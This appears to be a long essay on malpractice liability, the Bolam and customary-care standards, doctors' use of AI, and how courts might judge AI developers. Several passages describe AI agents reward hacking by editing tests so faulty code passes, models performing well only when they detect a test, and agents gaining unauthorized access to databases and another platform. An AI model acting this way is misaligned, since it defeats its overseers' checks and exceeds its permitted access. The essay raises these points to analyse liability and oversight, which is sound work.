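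Conflicting results are unsurprising because serious preventable injuries are rare, and chance can hide a change in their number. Suppose one patient in 1,000 suffers such an injury and a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year. It would have about ten injuries a year, give or take three by chance, and a 16% rise would add fewer than two. A hundred such hospitals would have about 1,000 injuries, give or take 32, and the same rise would add 160. A small study that finds no effect may therefore have missed a real one, which is Needleman's main objection to counting null results as evidence against deterrence. He adds that nearly all the studies of legal reform were consistent with worse care after liability fell, but imprecise estimates can also be consistent with no change or with better care.

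Bad care can also increase liability. Sage and Underhill note that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability by the number of claims, their cost or the cost of insurance, all of which increase when doctors are careless. If liability also makes care safer, the two effects can cancel out in the data. Studies of changes in the law mostly avoid this problem.

The studies also examine different legal rules. Adopting a national standard changes what doctors must do, a damage cap limits what they pay for failing to do it, and military immunity removes the threat of a lawsuit. The effects may also differ between patients. Cano-Urbina and Montanera (2018) argue that when the threat of liability falls, doctors provide less care to patients who already have good access to it and more to patients who don't. These effects could cancel out in an average over both groups.

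The evidence makes a large effect on safety unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Most of it concerns somewhat more or less liability. No study has observed ordinary medicine without malpractice law, so the results do not show that abolishing it would be harmless.

### How anesthesia turned lawsuits into rules

Anesthesia is the usual example of lawsuits making care safer, although the threat of paying damages was not enough on its own. In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were about 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for more than a tenth of malpractice insurers' payouts, and their premiums were rising steeply. In 1982, a television documentary warned that thousands of patients a year were dying or suffering brain damage in anesthesia accidents.

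A committee of anesthesiologists studied accident records from the insurer that covered Harvard's teaching hospitals. In many of the worst accidents, the patient had stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody had noticed in time. The committee wrote a short list of minimum requirements, which the hospitals adopted in 1985. An anesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards in 1986. From 1990 it also required a pulse oximeter, a clip-on sensor that measures oxygen in the blood.

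Meanwhile, the ASA had begun to pool closed claims from insurers across the country. Anesthesiologists visited the insurers' offices, read the files and recorded each accident on a standard form. Caplan, Posner and Cheney, who later ran the experiment on anesthesiologists' ratings of care, reported with colleagues in *Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (1990) that 522 of 1,541 claims involved breathing problems. Three causes accounted for about three-quarters of these: too little air reaching the lungs, a breathing tube placed in the esophagus by mistake, and difficulty inserting the tube. The reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented most injuries from the first two.

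One lawsuit could not have shown this, because a court hears about one patient and decides whether one doctor was careless. In a single case, a misplaced tube looks like that doctor's mistake. When the same mistake appears in hundreds of claims, it looks more like a problem with the way everyone works, and a device that warns the doctor becomes a better remedy than blame. Sage and Underhill make a similar point about medicine in general, noting that researchers have traced many errors to how hospitals are organized and that fear of blame can make doctors less open about what happened.

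The profession used its after-the-fact judgments to write the monitoring requirements, which replaced part of a vague standard with rules. For example, a jury can easily check whether an anesthetist left the room.

It is unclear how much the rules helped. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) reported that anesthesia deaths had fallen from about two per 10,000 patients in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000. But *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (Cheney, Posner and colleagues, 2006), which used the ASA's own data, found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had been falling since 1975, and that the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of pulse oximeters and carbon dioxide monitors. Better drugs and training may have contributed.

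Moller and colleagues tested the pulse oximeter directly in *Randomized Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry in 20,802 Patients* (1993). Doctors who had the device detected far more cases of low oxygen, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications or deaths. The trial was too small to show whether the device prevents deaths. If it prevents accidents that would otherwise kill one patient in 10,000, it would have saved about one patient in the half of the trial that used it.

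The conditions for learning from claims were unusually good. Surgeons and anesthetists perform similar procedures millions of times a year, the accidents fell into a few recurring types, insurers had kept the files, and the remedy was cheap. Most importantly, there were many accidents to study. Most patients in the breathing-related claims died or suffered brain damage, but the profession survived, and future patients could benefit from what doctors learned.

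### Controls that do not wait for an injury

Medicine has never relied on lawsuits alone, since doctors also pass through several controls before anyone is hurt. These controls may partly explain why military patients were not measurably harmed by being unable to sue. Their doctors still needed training, a license and permission to treat patients in a military hospital.

To qualify in a specialty, an American doctor normally completes four years of medical school, passes a national licensing examination in several parts, and trains under supervision in a hospital for at least three years. Practicing medicine without a license is a crime, even if no patient is harmed. But a license is an imprecise control because it usually allows a doctor to practice any kind of medicine.

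Hospitals use credentialing to limit which procedures a surgeon may perform. Before a surgeon may operate, the hospital checks the surgeon's training and record and grants privileges for particular procedures, so a surgeon may be allowed to remove a gallbladder but not to replace a heart valve. Federal law requires hospitals to consult the National Practitioner Data Bank, a record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions, when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years afterwards. A settlement can therefore affect a doctor's career even if it never changes the price of insurance.

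State medical boards, and in Britain the General Medical Council and its tribunals, can restrict or end a doctor's practice. They don't need to show that the doctor injured anyone, so they can act if a doctor comes to work drunk, for example. In practice they depend heavily on complaints, and many complaints follow an injury. Even then, discipline can keep a dangerous doctor away from future patients, which damages cannot do.

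Drugs face the strictest checks before use. Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries prescribed thalidomide, a sedative, to pregnant women, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Relatively few American families were affected, because Frances Kelsey, an American regulator, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Malpractice law could not have prevented the injuries, since the doctors who prescribed it were doing what their peers did. In 1962, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it. Since 1976, the riskiest new medical devices have also needed approval in the United States, although many others reach the market because they are similar to an existing device.

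No regulator approves operations. A surgeon who devises a new procedure needs a license, a hospital willing to allow it and a patient who consents, but does not have to prove to any public body that the procedure works. Patients therefore depend more on lawsuits and professional opinion to protect them from bad operations than from bad drugs. Under these conditions, surgeons went on performing radical mastectomies for decades without a clinical trial.

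## What happens when AI does the professional's work

A surgeon can try a new operation without official approval, but takes a legal risk if it departs from what colleagues do. A doctor who follows unusual advice from an AI system takes a similar risk. As more doctors come to rely on these systems, ignoring their advice may become a legal risk too.

### From confirmatory tool to required tool

Price, Gerke and Cohen described the first risk in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Their example is a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI system to recommend the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system may recommend the standard dose or an unusual one, the advice may be right or wrong for her, and the doctor may accept or reject it. Four of the eight combinations end in injury. If custom sets the standard of care, the doctor's liability in those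 four depends on the dose given, regardless of what the system advised. The doctor is protected in the two where the patient got the standard dose and exposed to liability in the two where she got the unusual one.

AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the conclusion that the legally safest way to use medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool". A doctor who uses it this way follows its advice only when it agrees with ordinary practice, and so ignores the advice most likely to improve on ordinary practice. Gerke still recommended this approach in October 2025, according to Medical Economics (2025), though she thought jurors might eventually see following AI as the reasonable choice.

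The Bolam test is more lenient, but its result depends largely on how the court describes the decision. Perhaps hardly any oncologists would support giving five times the usual dose, while many might support relying on a well-tested dosing system.

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) predicts the opposite risk, that malpractice law will require doctors to use AI once it is demonstrably better than they are at some kind of diagnosis. The paper cites the X-ray as a precedent. In 1910, a Washington court heard testimony that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". It held that failing to take one could not justify a directed verdict, in which the judge decides the case without leaving it to the jury. By 1928, an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim.

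The law can also adopt a technology too early. Froomkin and colleagues mention electronic monitors that track a baby's heartbeat during labor. Early studies suggested these would halve deaths during labor and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies cast doubt on this, but patients kept winning malpractice verdicts, and most American births now involve a monitor.

Their prediction may be right in the long run, but both English and American law protect doctors who are slow to change. As long as a responsible group of radiologists still reads scans unaided, England's Bolam test protects radiologists who do the same, unless their reasons are illogical. The American "two schools of thought" doctrine has a similar effect. Doctors may be slow to regard AI as standard. Another Medical Economics article (2025) describes focus groups in which 18 American and European surgeons did not see AI as part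 of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

Berz argues that better average performance should not by itself create a duty to use AI. She would also require regulatory approval, enough information about the system's data and limits for a doctor to judge when to trust it, and endorsement by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the NHS. Once those conditions were met, a doctor who did not use the system would have to explain why. The doctor could reasonably say that the patient was unlike those the system was designed for, but a vague unease about computers would not be enough.

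One of her reasons is that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued. This is a good argument about causation, because an excellent doctor might have done no better with the system's help. It is weaker on breach, because the standard of care is objective and courts do not normally ask how good the individual doctor is. A below-average doctor also has the most to gain from help. Her argument about information is stronger. A doctor who cannot tell how often a system is wrong about patients like the one being treated cannot estimate how much harm using it would prevent, as the Hand formula requires.

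### Official guidance in 2026

The most authoritative English guidance, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, concludes that existing law can handle most disputes over AI. The statement does not bind courts, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, professionals who do not check an AI system's output are likely to be negligent, and those who fail to use AI when a reasonable colleague would have may be negligent too.

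Clyde & Co, a law firm that handles clinical negligence claims, applies the taskforce's statement to medicine in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). One of the statement's examples is a radiologist who does not use a system that is good at finding tumors. The patient could argue that this choice fails the logical analysis required by *Bolitho*. The firm still expects the Bolam test to remain central. It advises doctors who consult a chatbot to record why they used it, what they asked, and why they agreed with the answer.

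In the United States, too, state laws and medical boards increasingly hold clinicians ultimately responsible for accepting or rejecting AI recommendations (Shryock, 2026, *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?*). A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association in March 2026 went further, proposing model legislation to stop medical boards from licensing AI "providers" to practice independently.

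None of this guidance is a court decision. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who wrote the foreword to the English statement, noted that few AI liability cases had reached the courts. For now, the best evidence of how American juries might decide such cases comes from experiments.

### How mock jurors treat doctors who use AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer turned the ovarian cancer example into an experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In March 2020, 2,060 American adults each read one of four versions of the story. The AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams or an unusual one of 4,500, and the doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers excluded about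 a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions, but found the same pattern when they included everyone.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to Germany. They included 248 German doctors because court-appointed experts have great influence over malpractice verdicts there. The table compares the average ratings with what a strict customary standard would imply.

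| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose given | Exposed under customary care? | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | About 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

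The Americans surveyed in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who accepted unusual AI advice to the one who rejected it and gave the standard dose, so custom was not all they cared about. By 2023 the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Both studies therefore suggest that rejecting unusual AI advice gives a doctor little protection with jurors, but only the first suggests that following it is safer. In both, the American participants were hardest on the doctor who departed from standard care against the system's advice.

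These participants gave ratings instead of reaching a verdict, and they did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate. In a real trial, an expert would tell jurors that five times the normal dose was far outside accepted practice, which might matter more to them than the computer's advice.

Radiology raises a different problem, because the AI can leave a record of what the doctor missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists in two invented lawsuits. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions, which differed in whether an AI system had also read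 the scan, what it found, and whether participants learned its error rate.

In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it, although the radiologist's mistake was the same. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Only a third sided with the patient when the AI had missed the bleeding and they were told how often its all-clear results were mistaken.

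Jurors can reasonably think worse of a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning, since the warning was a reason to look again, but they also need to know how many of the AI's warnings are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 scans show bleeding, and that the AI flags 18 of those 20 and also 78 healthy scans. More than 80% of its warnings are then false, and a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right. Only the dismissals that turn out to be wrong lead to lawsuits, so hearing about one correct warning may add to a jury's hindsight bias by making the AI seem far more reliable than it was.

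Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study in which Bernstein's team used the same brain case to test a possible defense, looking at the scan twice. Nearly 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had looked once, compared with 53% for one who had looked twice, a figure also reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The second look may protect the radiologist, but it uses up some of the time AI was supposed to save.

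Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists now have strong reasons not to disagree with AI. A radiologist who follows a false warning may order an unnecessary scan, while one who dismisses a true warning may lose a lawsuit. If most radiologists follow every warning as a result, doing so could become the standard of care without any evidence that patients benefit.

### Judging the AI itself

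Clyde & Co point out that under this approach, a patient's malpractice claim fails if the doctor reasonably relied on an AI system that turned out to be wrong, because the doctor was not careless. The patient must then try to sue the company that made or supplied the system. Sometimes no doctor is involved. In 2026 a Florida pastor, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI, alleging that he relied on ChatGPT's medical advice and nearly died. His lawyer said that a physician who gave such advice would be guilty of malpractice, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should not replace medical care.

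Nobody can sue an AI system, because the law treats it as property. But a court could ask whether the system behaved as it should have, and make a company pay if it did not. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine how a system pursues goals, what it predicts, and what safeguards it has. The safeguards would stand in for a standard of care, and the court would use all three to trace the harm to the people who built, adapted or used the system.

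In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the law professor Ryan Abbott argues that when an AI system does a job that people used to do, the law should judge its actions as it would judge a person's. The company that supplies a self-driving car, for example, would pay for a crash that a reasonable driver would have avoided. To qualify for this treatment, the supplier would first have to show that the system is generally safer than a reasonable person. Abbott considers this more lenient than strict liability for defective products, and thinks it would encourage companies to replace people with safer machines.

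Later, when machines do most of the driving, Abbott would hold human drivers to the standard of a reasonable robot, and they could be negligent for failing to match it. This is Froomkin and colleagues' prediction applied to the whole job instead of a single tool.

The first stage is awkward because machines make different mistakes from people. Suppose that human drivers cause ten serious crashes over some distance and an AI system causes two over the same distance. Those two might be crashes that any attentive human would have avoided, such as driving into a stationary truck. The supplier would then be liable for both, even though its system caused eight fewer crashes than human drivers. In the second stage, the court would compare one machine with other machines and would have to decide which ones count as peers.

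Anthropic uses human professionals as a guide to how its Claude models should act, rather than as a test of liability. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the character and behavior it wants the models to have. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to ask what "a highly ethical, conscientious, and effective professional" would do in its position, then adjust the answer for the ways Claude differs from a person. Its examples of good professional conduct include working carefully when nobody will check, being honest about mistakes, and staying within the limits of the task.

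This test, like Bolam's, gives no formal definition of good work. But McNair told the jury that ordinary skill was enough, whereas Anthropic asks for exemplary conduct. The test also applies before the model acts, and it compares the model with human professionals, so a bad habit would fail even if every AI system shared it. Its weakness is that the model has to work out for itself what the exemplary professional would do. The constitution acknowledges that the role of AI collaborator is new and has no tested tradition of professional norms.

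### Why instructions are never complete

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield give a theoretical reason for relying on outside norms. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. Developers usually train such a system with a reward, a score for how well it is doing. The paper compares this reward to an employment contract. Economists have long known that contracts are incomplete, because the people who write them cannot foresee every situation, describe everything they do foresee, or always measure what they care about.

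Suppose an employer tells a worker to carry boxes across a room as quickly as possible, and a vase later appears in the way. The worker walks around it even though the contract does not mention vases, because law, custom and ordinary expectations fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but that penalty would not cover other obstacles, such as a sleeping cat.

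Employers face a related problem when they can measure only part of a job. If a school pays teachers only for test scores, teachers may neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a weaker bonus can produce better teaching. Similarly, a stronger reward can make an AI system worse at everything the reward does not measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building systems that can work out what a human community would expect in situations the instructions don't cover.

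Medicine already works like this. Bolam's consent form didn't specify whether the doctor would use a muscle relaxant, so professional practice filled the gap, and experts told the jury what that practice was.

### The argument from trusted professionals

These ideas suggest an argument from precedent. Patients trust doctors with their lives even though nobody can formally define competent medicine. They can do so because doctors learn their profession's norms in training, and peers and courts can judge doubtful decisions afterwards. If AI systems can learn such norms and others can judge their actions, AI should not need a formal definition of good behavior either.

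The argument is a good answer to the claim that AI cannot be safe until someone writes down exactly what it should do, since no profession meets that requirement. But the precedent covers people who can be punished, who mostly make mistakes independently of one another, and whose colleagues sometimes disagree with them. AI systems differ on all three points.

Damages cannot deter a model as they deter a person, because a model has no money or career to protect. Even a fully insured doctor finds being sued unpleasant. Damages still have some influence, at least for harms the developer can afford to pay for, because the developer can respond by retraining or withdrawing the model. But damages do not explain most of the care that doctors take. Few negligently injured patients file a claim, so the fear of having to pay is a weak motive. Training, habit, concern for patients and the opinion of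 colleagues probably matter more. A model's developer has to supply a substitute for all of these through training.

Training may teach something else. The reward usually depends on a grader, a person or program that scores the model's work. Suppose a medical model's grader gives higher scores to long lists of warnings, while patients need clear advice. A model that earns enough reward for these lists may learn to give them even when they do not help the patient.

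The theory of incomplete contracts would predict roughly this, since the grade is the part of the job that is measured. This is a serious problem for the argument from precedent, which relies on someone judging the work afterwards. The surgeon in *De Freitas* falsified his notes, but courts do not expect most surgeons to put the record ahead of the patient. A developer would need evidence that its training had not taught a model to do the same with its own work.

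Copies of a model also fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding how a drug works. About ten of them will be wrong, and the other 990 can correct them or testify against them. If the doctors are replaced with 1,000 copies of one model that has the same 1% chance of misunderstanding the drug, there is a 1% chance that every copy is wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but when the model is wrong, a second opinion from another copy is useless. If a court treated the copies as a responsible body of opinion, it would be relying on a single opinion.

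Members of a human profession sometimes fail together too, as surgeons did with the radical mastectomy, but there were always at least some who could come to doubt the operation. Copies of a model make similar choices, so their mistakes add up, and Anthropic's constitution lists this among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. Using models from several developers would help, though less if the companies train them on similar data.

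Froomkin and colleagues describe how such an error could persist. If doctors always follow an AI system's diagnosis, hospital records will contain only the results of treatments based on its diagnoses. When a diagnosis is wrong, nobody tries the treatment that would have revealed the mistake, and the next system learns from the same records. They call this a "diagnostic monoculture", and to prevent it they would have the standard of care require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis. They admit this would be expensive. If the system is better than doctors, some patients would also be worse off when a doctor overruled it.

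### When AI peers share bad habits

A peer standard also assumes that the peers have mostly good habits. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might learn bad habits from one another. One is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task.

Suppose 256 AI agents are writing a large program together, and each must make its code pass a set of tests. One agent edits the tests so that its faulty code passes, and the agent supervising the project accepts the result. If the other agents can see this, some may do the same, and still more may copy them.

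A standard based on what AI agents customarily do could therefore get worse quickly. In *Brune v. Belinkoff*, the anesthesiologists of New Bedford had all come to give too much of a drug, and the court corrected them by comparing them with doctors elsewhere. With AI agents, a bad custom might form within a single project, and agents elsewhere might be copies of the same models.

The Bolam test might hold up better, because it depends on what peers accept as proper rather than what they do. An agent that cheats alongside its teammates might still answer, if asked separately, that cheating was wrong. Similarly, diabetes specialists recommended more tests than most doctors gave. But a developer would have to check this before using AI agents to judge one another's work, since an agent that has just watched a cheat succeed may have changed its opinion as well as its behavior. It would be safer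 to keep the judging agents away from the work they judge, or to let people set the standard.

### Testing and correcting a model

The best reply to these objections is that developers can examine and change models in ways that are impossible with doctors. A developer can give a model the same case 1,000 times to see how often it makes a mistake, which no hospital could do with a surgeon. Before the model treats anyone, the developer can also test it on thousands of different cases, including rare emergencies that a doctor might see once in a career. The developer can then change one detail at a time, such as the patient's age, to see whether the model's advice changes when it should not.

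Testing could also remove some of the problems that make malpractice verdicts unreliable. Anesthesiologists rated the same care more harshly when they knew the patient's injury was permanent. Reviewers of a model's advice can see exactly the information the model had, without knowing the outcome. They can also review a random sample of its work instead of waiting for the few injured patients who sue.

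Even causation might become easier to prove. In *Bolitho*, the court had to rely on the registrar's account of what she would have done if she had come to the boy's bedside. If a model had failed to respond, investigators could restore the same version, give it the same information and see what it advised. They would need complete records, and a model may give different answers to the same question. Clyde & Co warn that a patient could lose because it is hard to reproduce what an AI system would have generated if used properly.

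AI's clearest advantage is in correcting mistakes. Doctors can take a decade to adopt a better treatment, and some never do. Copies of a model fail together, but a developer that finds a mistake can retrain the model and replace every copy. However, an update that fixes one error may introduce another in every copy at once, which is a reason to test each new version as if it were a new model.

For a task such as reading scans, these advantages may well outweigh the objections. But they depend on the model behaving in tests as it does at work. A model that has learned to produce what its grader rewards may do well whenever it detects a test, and retraining it on its failures may only teach it what the grader checks. Developers can reduce this risk by disguising tests as ordinary work and comparing the results with what models do in actual use.

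Someone must also know the right answers. A hospital testing a diagnostic system can ask experienced radiologists, or wait to see which patients turn out to have cancer, but a company testing an agent that supervises 255 other agents has no established profession to ask.

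## Whether AI developers have a practice that courts could apply

AI developers don't belong to an established profession, but a court could ask how other developers work. If a model caused an injury, engineers from rival companies could testify about how they test their own models, as psychiatrists testified about ECT in Bolam's case. It is harder to say whether the court should defer to them, since the law doesn't give most trades that deference.

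### Choi's three conditions

Choi (2024) argues in *AI Malpractice* that customary care suits an occupation when its practitioners must rely on contested judgment because the science is uncertain, when some of their work will end badly even if they do it well, and when society needs the service anyway. In such an occupation, jurors who see only the bad outcome would blame competent people too easily, and the public might lose faith in an essential service.

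These conditions concern the work rather than the status of the people who do it. Choi thinks that licenses, degrees and codes of ethics are neither necessary nor sufficient. He writes that courts created the doctrine when medicine had little prestige and doctors were fighting among themselves, and that they later stopped deferring to architects and engineers. In Peters's history, however, courts deferred more to doctors as doctors rose in status. If Peters is right, judges may want to see something like a profession before they defer to AI developers.

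Choi tests the first condition, contested judgment, by comparing AI with ordinary software. Programmers write software line by line, and any path through the code can contain a fault, so nobody can test a large program completely. A neural network, the kind of AI now in general use, learns from data instead. The developer chooses the network's structure, the learning method and a few settings, then collects the data and starts the training. Developers make many of these choices by trial and error, but the choices are few, and developers mostly copy what has worked before. They can also measure the result, for example by training a model on 8,000 labeled X-rays and counting its mistakes on 2,000 others. Choi therefore finds less room for judgment in AI than in software, and expects experts to agree more as the field matures.

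The second condition is easily met. A model only approximates the world, so it will sometimes be wrong however careful its developer is.

Choi thought AI did not yet meet the third condition. Losing doctors, lawyers or software would cause acute hardship, whereas AI in early 2024 mostly improved services that already existed. He compares AI to early aviation. In 1938, the American Law Institute's first restatement of tort law classed flying as "ultrahazardous" because pilots could not control planes as reliably as drivers controlled cars, a crash could do serious harm, and flying was not yet common or essential. Lawmakers imposed strict liability, which faded as flying became safe and ordinary.

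Choi proposes a similar sequence for AI. Developers would face strict liability for now. Once AI became part of ordinary life, courts would apply customary care to questions on which experts still disagreed, and reasonable care to those on which they agreed.

Choi (2024) was friendlier to negligence in an essay later that year, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. He suggests that customary care is arguably a better fit than reasonable care while methods are changing quickly. Under a customary care standard, AI experts would have to explain the industry's custom in court, and courts could still find obviously unacceptable practices negligent. He leaves strict liability as the preferred choice for people who think AI is not ready for public release.

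Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, agrees with strict liability in the near term, but shows how the later choice between reasonable care and a professional standard could affect a case. In 2023, OpenAI published an account of the dangers it had identified in its model and what it had done about them. A jury applying reasonable care could decide that those efforts were inadequate, or that the company should not have released the model so widely. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could reply that it was doing more than most similar companies. Crootof also worries that an early decision could bind later courts after the technology has changed, because judges choose the standard and their choice becomes precedent.

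### What AI's spread has changed

The third condition has changed most since 2024. Doctors, programmers and office workers now use AI routinely, so it is common, as flying was not in 1938. Whether it is essential depends on what counts as the service. A hospital may come to rely on a model it already uses, and switching it off could hurt patients, but nobody relies on a model that its developer has not released. A surgeon often cannot postpone an operation without endangering the patient, but a developer that postpones a release for two months of extra tests mainly loses sales and part of its lead. Its future users also lose two months of benefits, which matters but is seldom an emergency. Decisions about releasing a more capable model are probably the most dangerous that developers make, and this condition gives those decisions only a weak claim to deference.

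The first condition has become easier to meet. Testing a model on held-back data works well when every question has a known answer, but Choi noted that models that generate new material are much harder to check. A developer cannot use a labeled data set to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon or would deceive its supervisors, so it has to decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model and how much danger to accept. Choi's essay adds that the U.S. government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk leaves decisions about acceptable risk to human judgment and acknowledges that experts lack agreed ways to measure the risks.

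Serious accidents have also become less hypothetical. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to databases. But Choi's second condition is about harm that competent people cannot avoid. If better isolation would have stopped a model from breaking into someone's database, the accident is a reason to hold the developer liable.

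The spread of AI does not automatically move developers to the second stage of Choi's sequence. Courts might defer to them about how to train a medical model that hospitals already need, but not about whether to release its successor. Crootof suggests this kind of division when she asks whether the choice has to be all or nothing.

### Licensing the engineers first

Choi doubts that a young field without agreed standards should count as a profession. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma replies that the field's youth and lack of agreed standards are reasons to make it one. She would require engineers to be licensed before building commercial AI products. A federal board would define the work, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline engineers who broke them. Engineers who met the standards would be protected by the customary care standard, which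 Sharma thinks courts will refuse to apply to a field without mandatory licenses.

One proposed precedent is nineteenth-century medicine. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons who dropped their instruments picked them up and went on operating. Patients responded by filing more malpractice suits than ever before. Doctors then campaigned for licenses, lengthened their training and introduced difficult entrance examinations, partly to win back the public's trust.

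The comparison with medicine is weakest on who makes the decisions. A doctor usually chooses the patient's treatment, while executives decide when to release a model that hundreds of engineers helped to build. Sharma answers that a license gives engineers grounds to refuse orders. Just as a hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice, a company could not order a licensed engineer to skip a required test. She would also make the person who gives final approval responsible for the whole product. She takes this idea from the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each colleague was responsible for his own part, but the civil engineers' professional society held that whoever puts a seal on the final design is responsible for all of it.

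A personal duty of this kind might make some engineers braver, but the company would still choose who signs, and could choose someone unlikely to object. The signer would also depend on the company for pay, test results and the computing power to run more tests. An outside signer would be more independent, but would be closer to a government inspector than to a member of a self-governing profession.

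Sharma would not require licenses for engineers who explore the technology in research labs, since they are not building products for the public. This leaves another gap, because a model can do damage before its developer sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Sharma accepts that professions have used licensing boards to lower standards, protect bad members and keep out competitors. State medical boards are short of staff and money. American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, which is hard to justify by the risks of the work. She would fund the AI board properly, appoint members of the public and as many non-practicing engineers as practicing ones, and let a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards. These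 measures would make capture less likely, but engineers who trained together and may hope to work for the same few companies would still share an outlook.

Licenses could also favor large companies, which can pay for training and insurance more easily than a start-up with five engineers. Sharma expects the opposite, because an engineer with a portable license could leave a large company and use the license to reassure investors in a new one. For the most capable models, licenses may have little effect on competition, since few companies can afford the computing power to train one. Sharma acknowledges that professionalization could take years.

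### Who the peers would be

If courts agreed to judge developers by their peers, they would first have to choose the specialty, and *De Freitas* shows how much can depend on that choice. Choi cites a 2019 estimate of between 22,000 and 300,000 AI specialists worldwide, depending on who counts as one. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, known as frontier models. If the specialty is testing these models, nearly all the peers work for the defendant or its rivals. Including university researchers and independent evaluators would add many people who have never had full access to such a model.

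When a field has only a few competitors, a bad practice can persist even if none of them likes it. Suppose there are five developers, and a month of extra testing would cost any one of them $50 million in lost sales if it tested alone, but very little if all five did it. Each might prefer that everyone test for longer, but none wants to go first, so shorter testing remains the custom. Strict customary care would then protect all five. The Bolam test might not, because an honest engineer could testify that developers do not really accept the shorter testing as proper, although that engineer would be accusing his or her own employer.

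In April 2025, OpenAI openly allowed for this kind of pressure in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests for severe dangers. The company said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make sure that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A standard based on what peers do would give every company a similar option without requiring it to make those promises.

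Secrecy makes the custom hard to prove. Even in medicine, where doctors publish their methods and train in one another's hospitals, expert witnesses often have to guess what their colleagues do. AI developers keep many details of their tests confidential, so an independent expert may know only what the companies publish. A rival's employee knows one company's practice well but may have a duty not to disclose it. A survey like the one Graber and colleagues sent to doctors in Iowa would need only a few replies, but the companies would have to be willing to answer.

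Experts also disagree about how dangerous the work is. Choi points out that leading AI researchers have warned of human extinction, and asks whether an occupation should govern itself when many of its most prominent members think it cannot. In *Maynard*, both sides could at least agree that untreated cancer kills and that a damaged nerve harms the voice, whereas AI experts can disagree about whether a precaution prevents a catastrophe or nothing at all. If disagreement among respectable experts is enough to clear a defendant, it would clear developers on many of the most important questions.

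### One release under different tests

An invented case shows how the standards would differ. A company is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. It tests the model on hacking exercises that its rivals also use, and the model fails the hardest ones. Several outside researchers have warned that these exercises give models too little time and that a longer test would reveal much more dangerous abilities, but no developer runs one. The company releases the model, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital network, causing $1 billion of damage.

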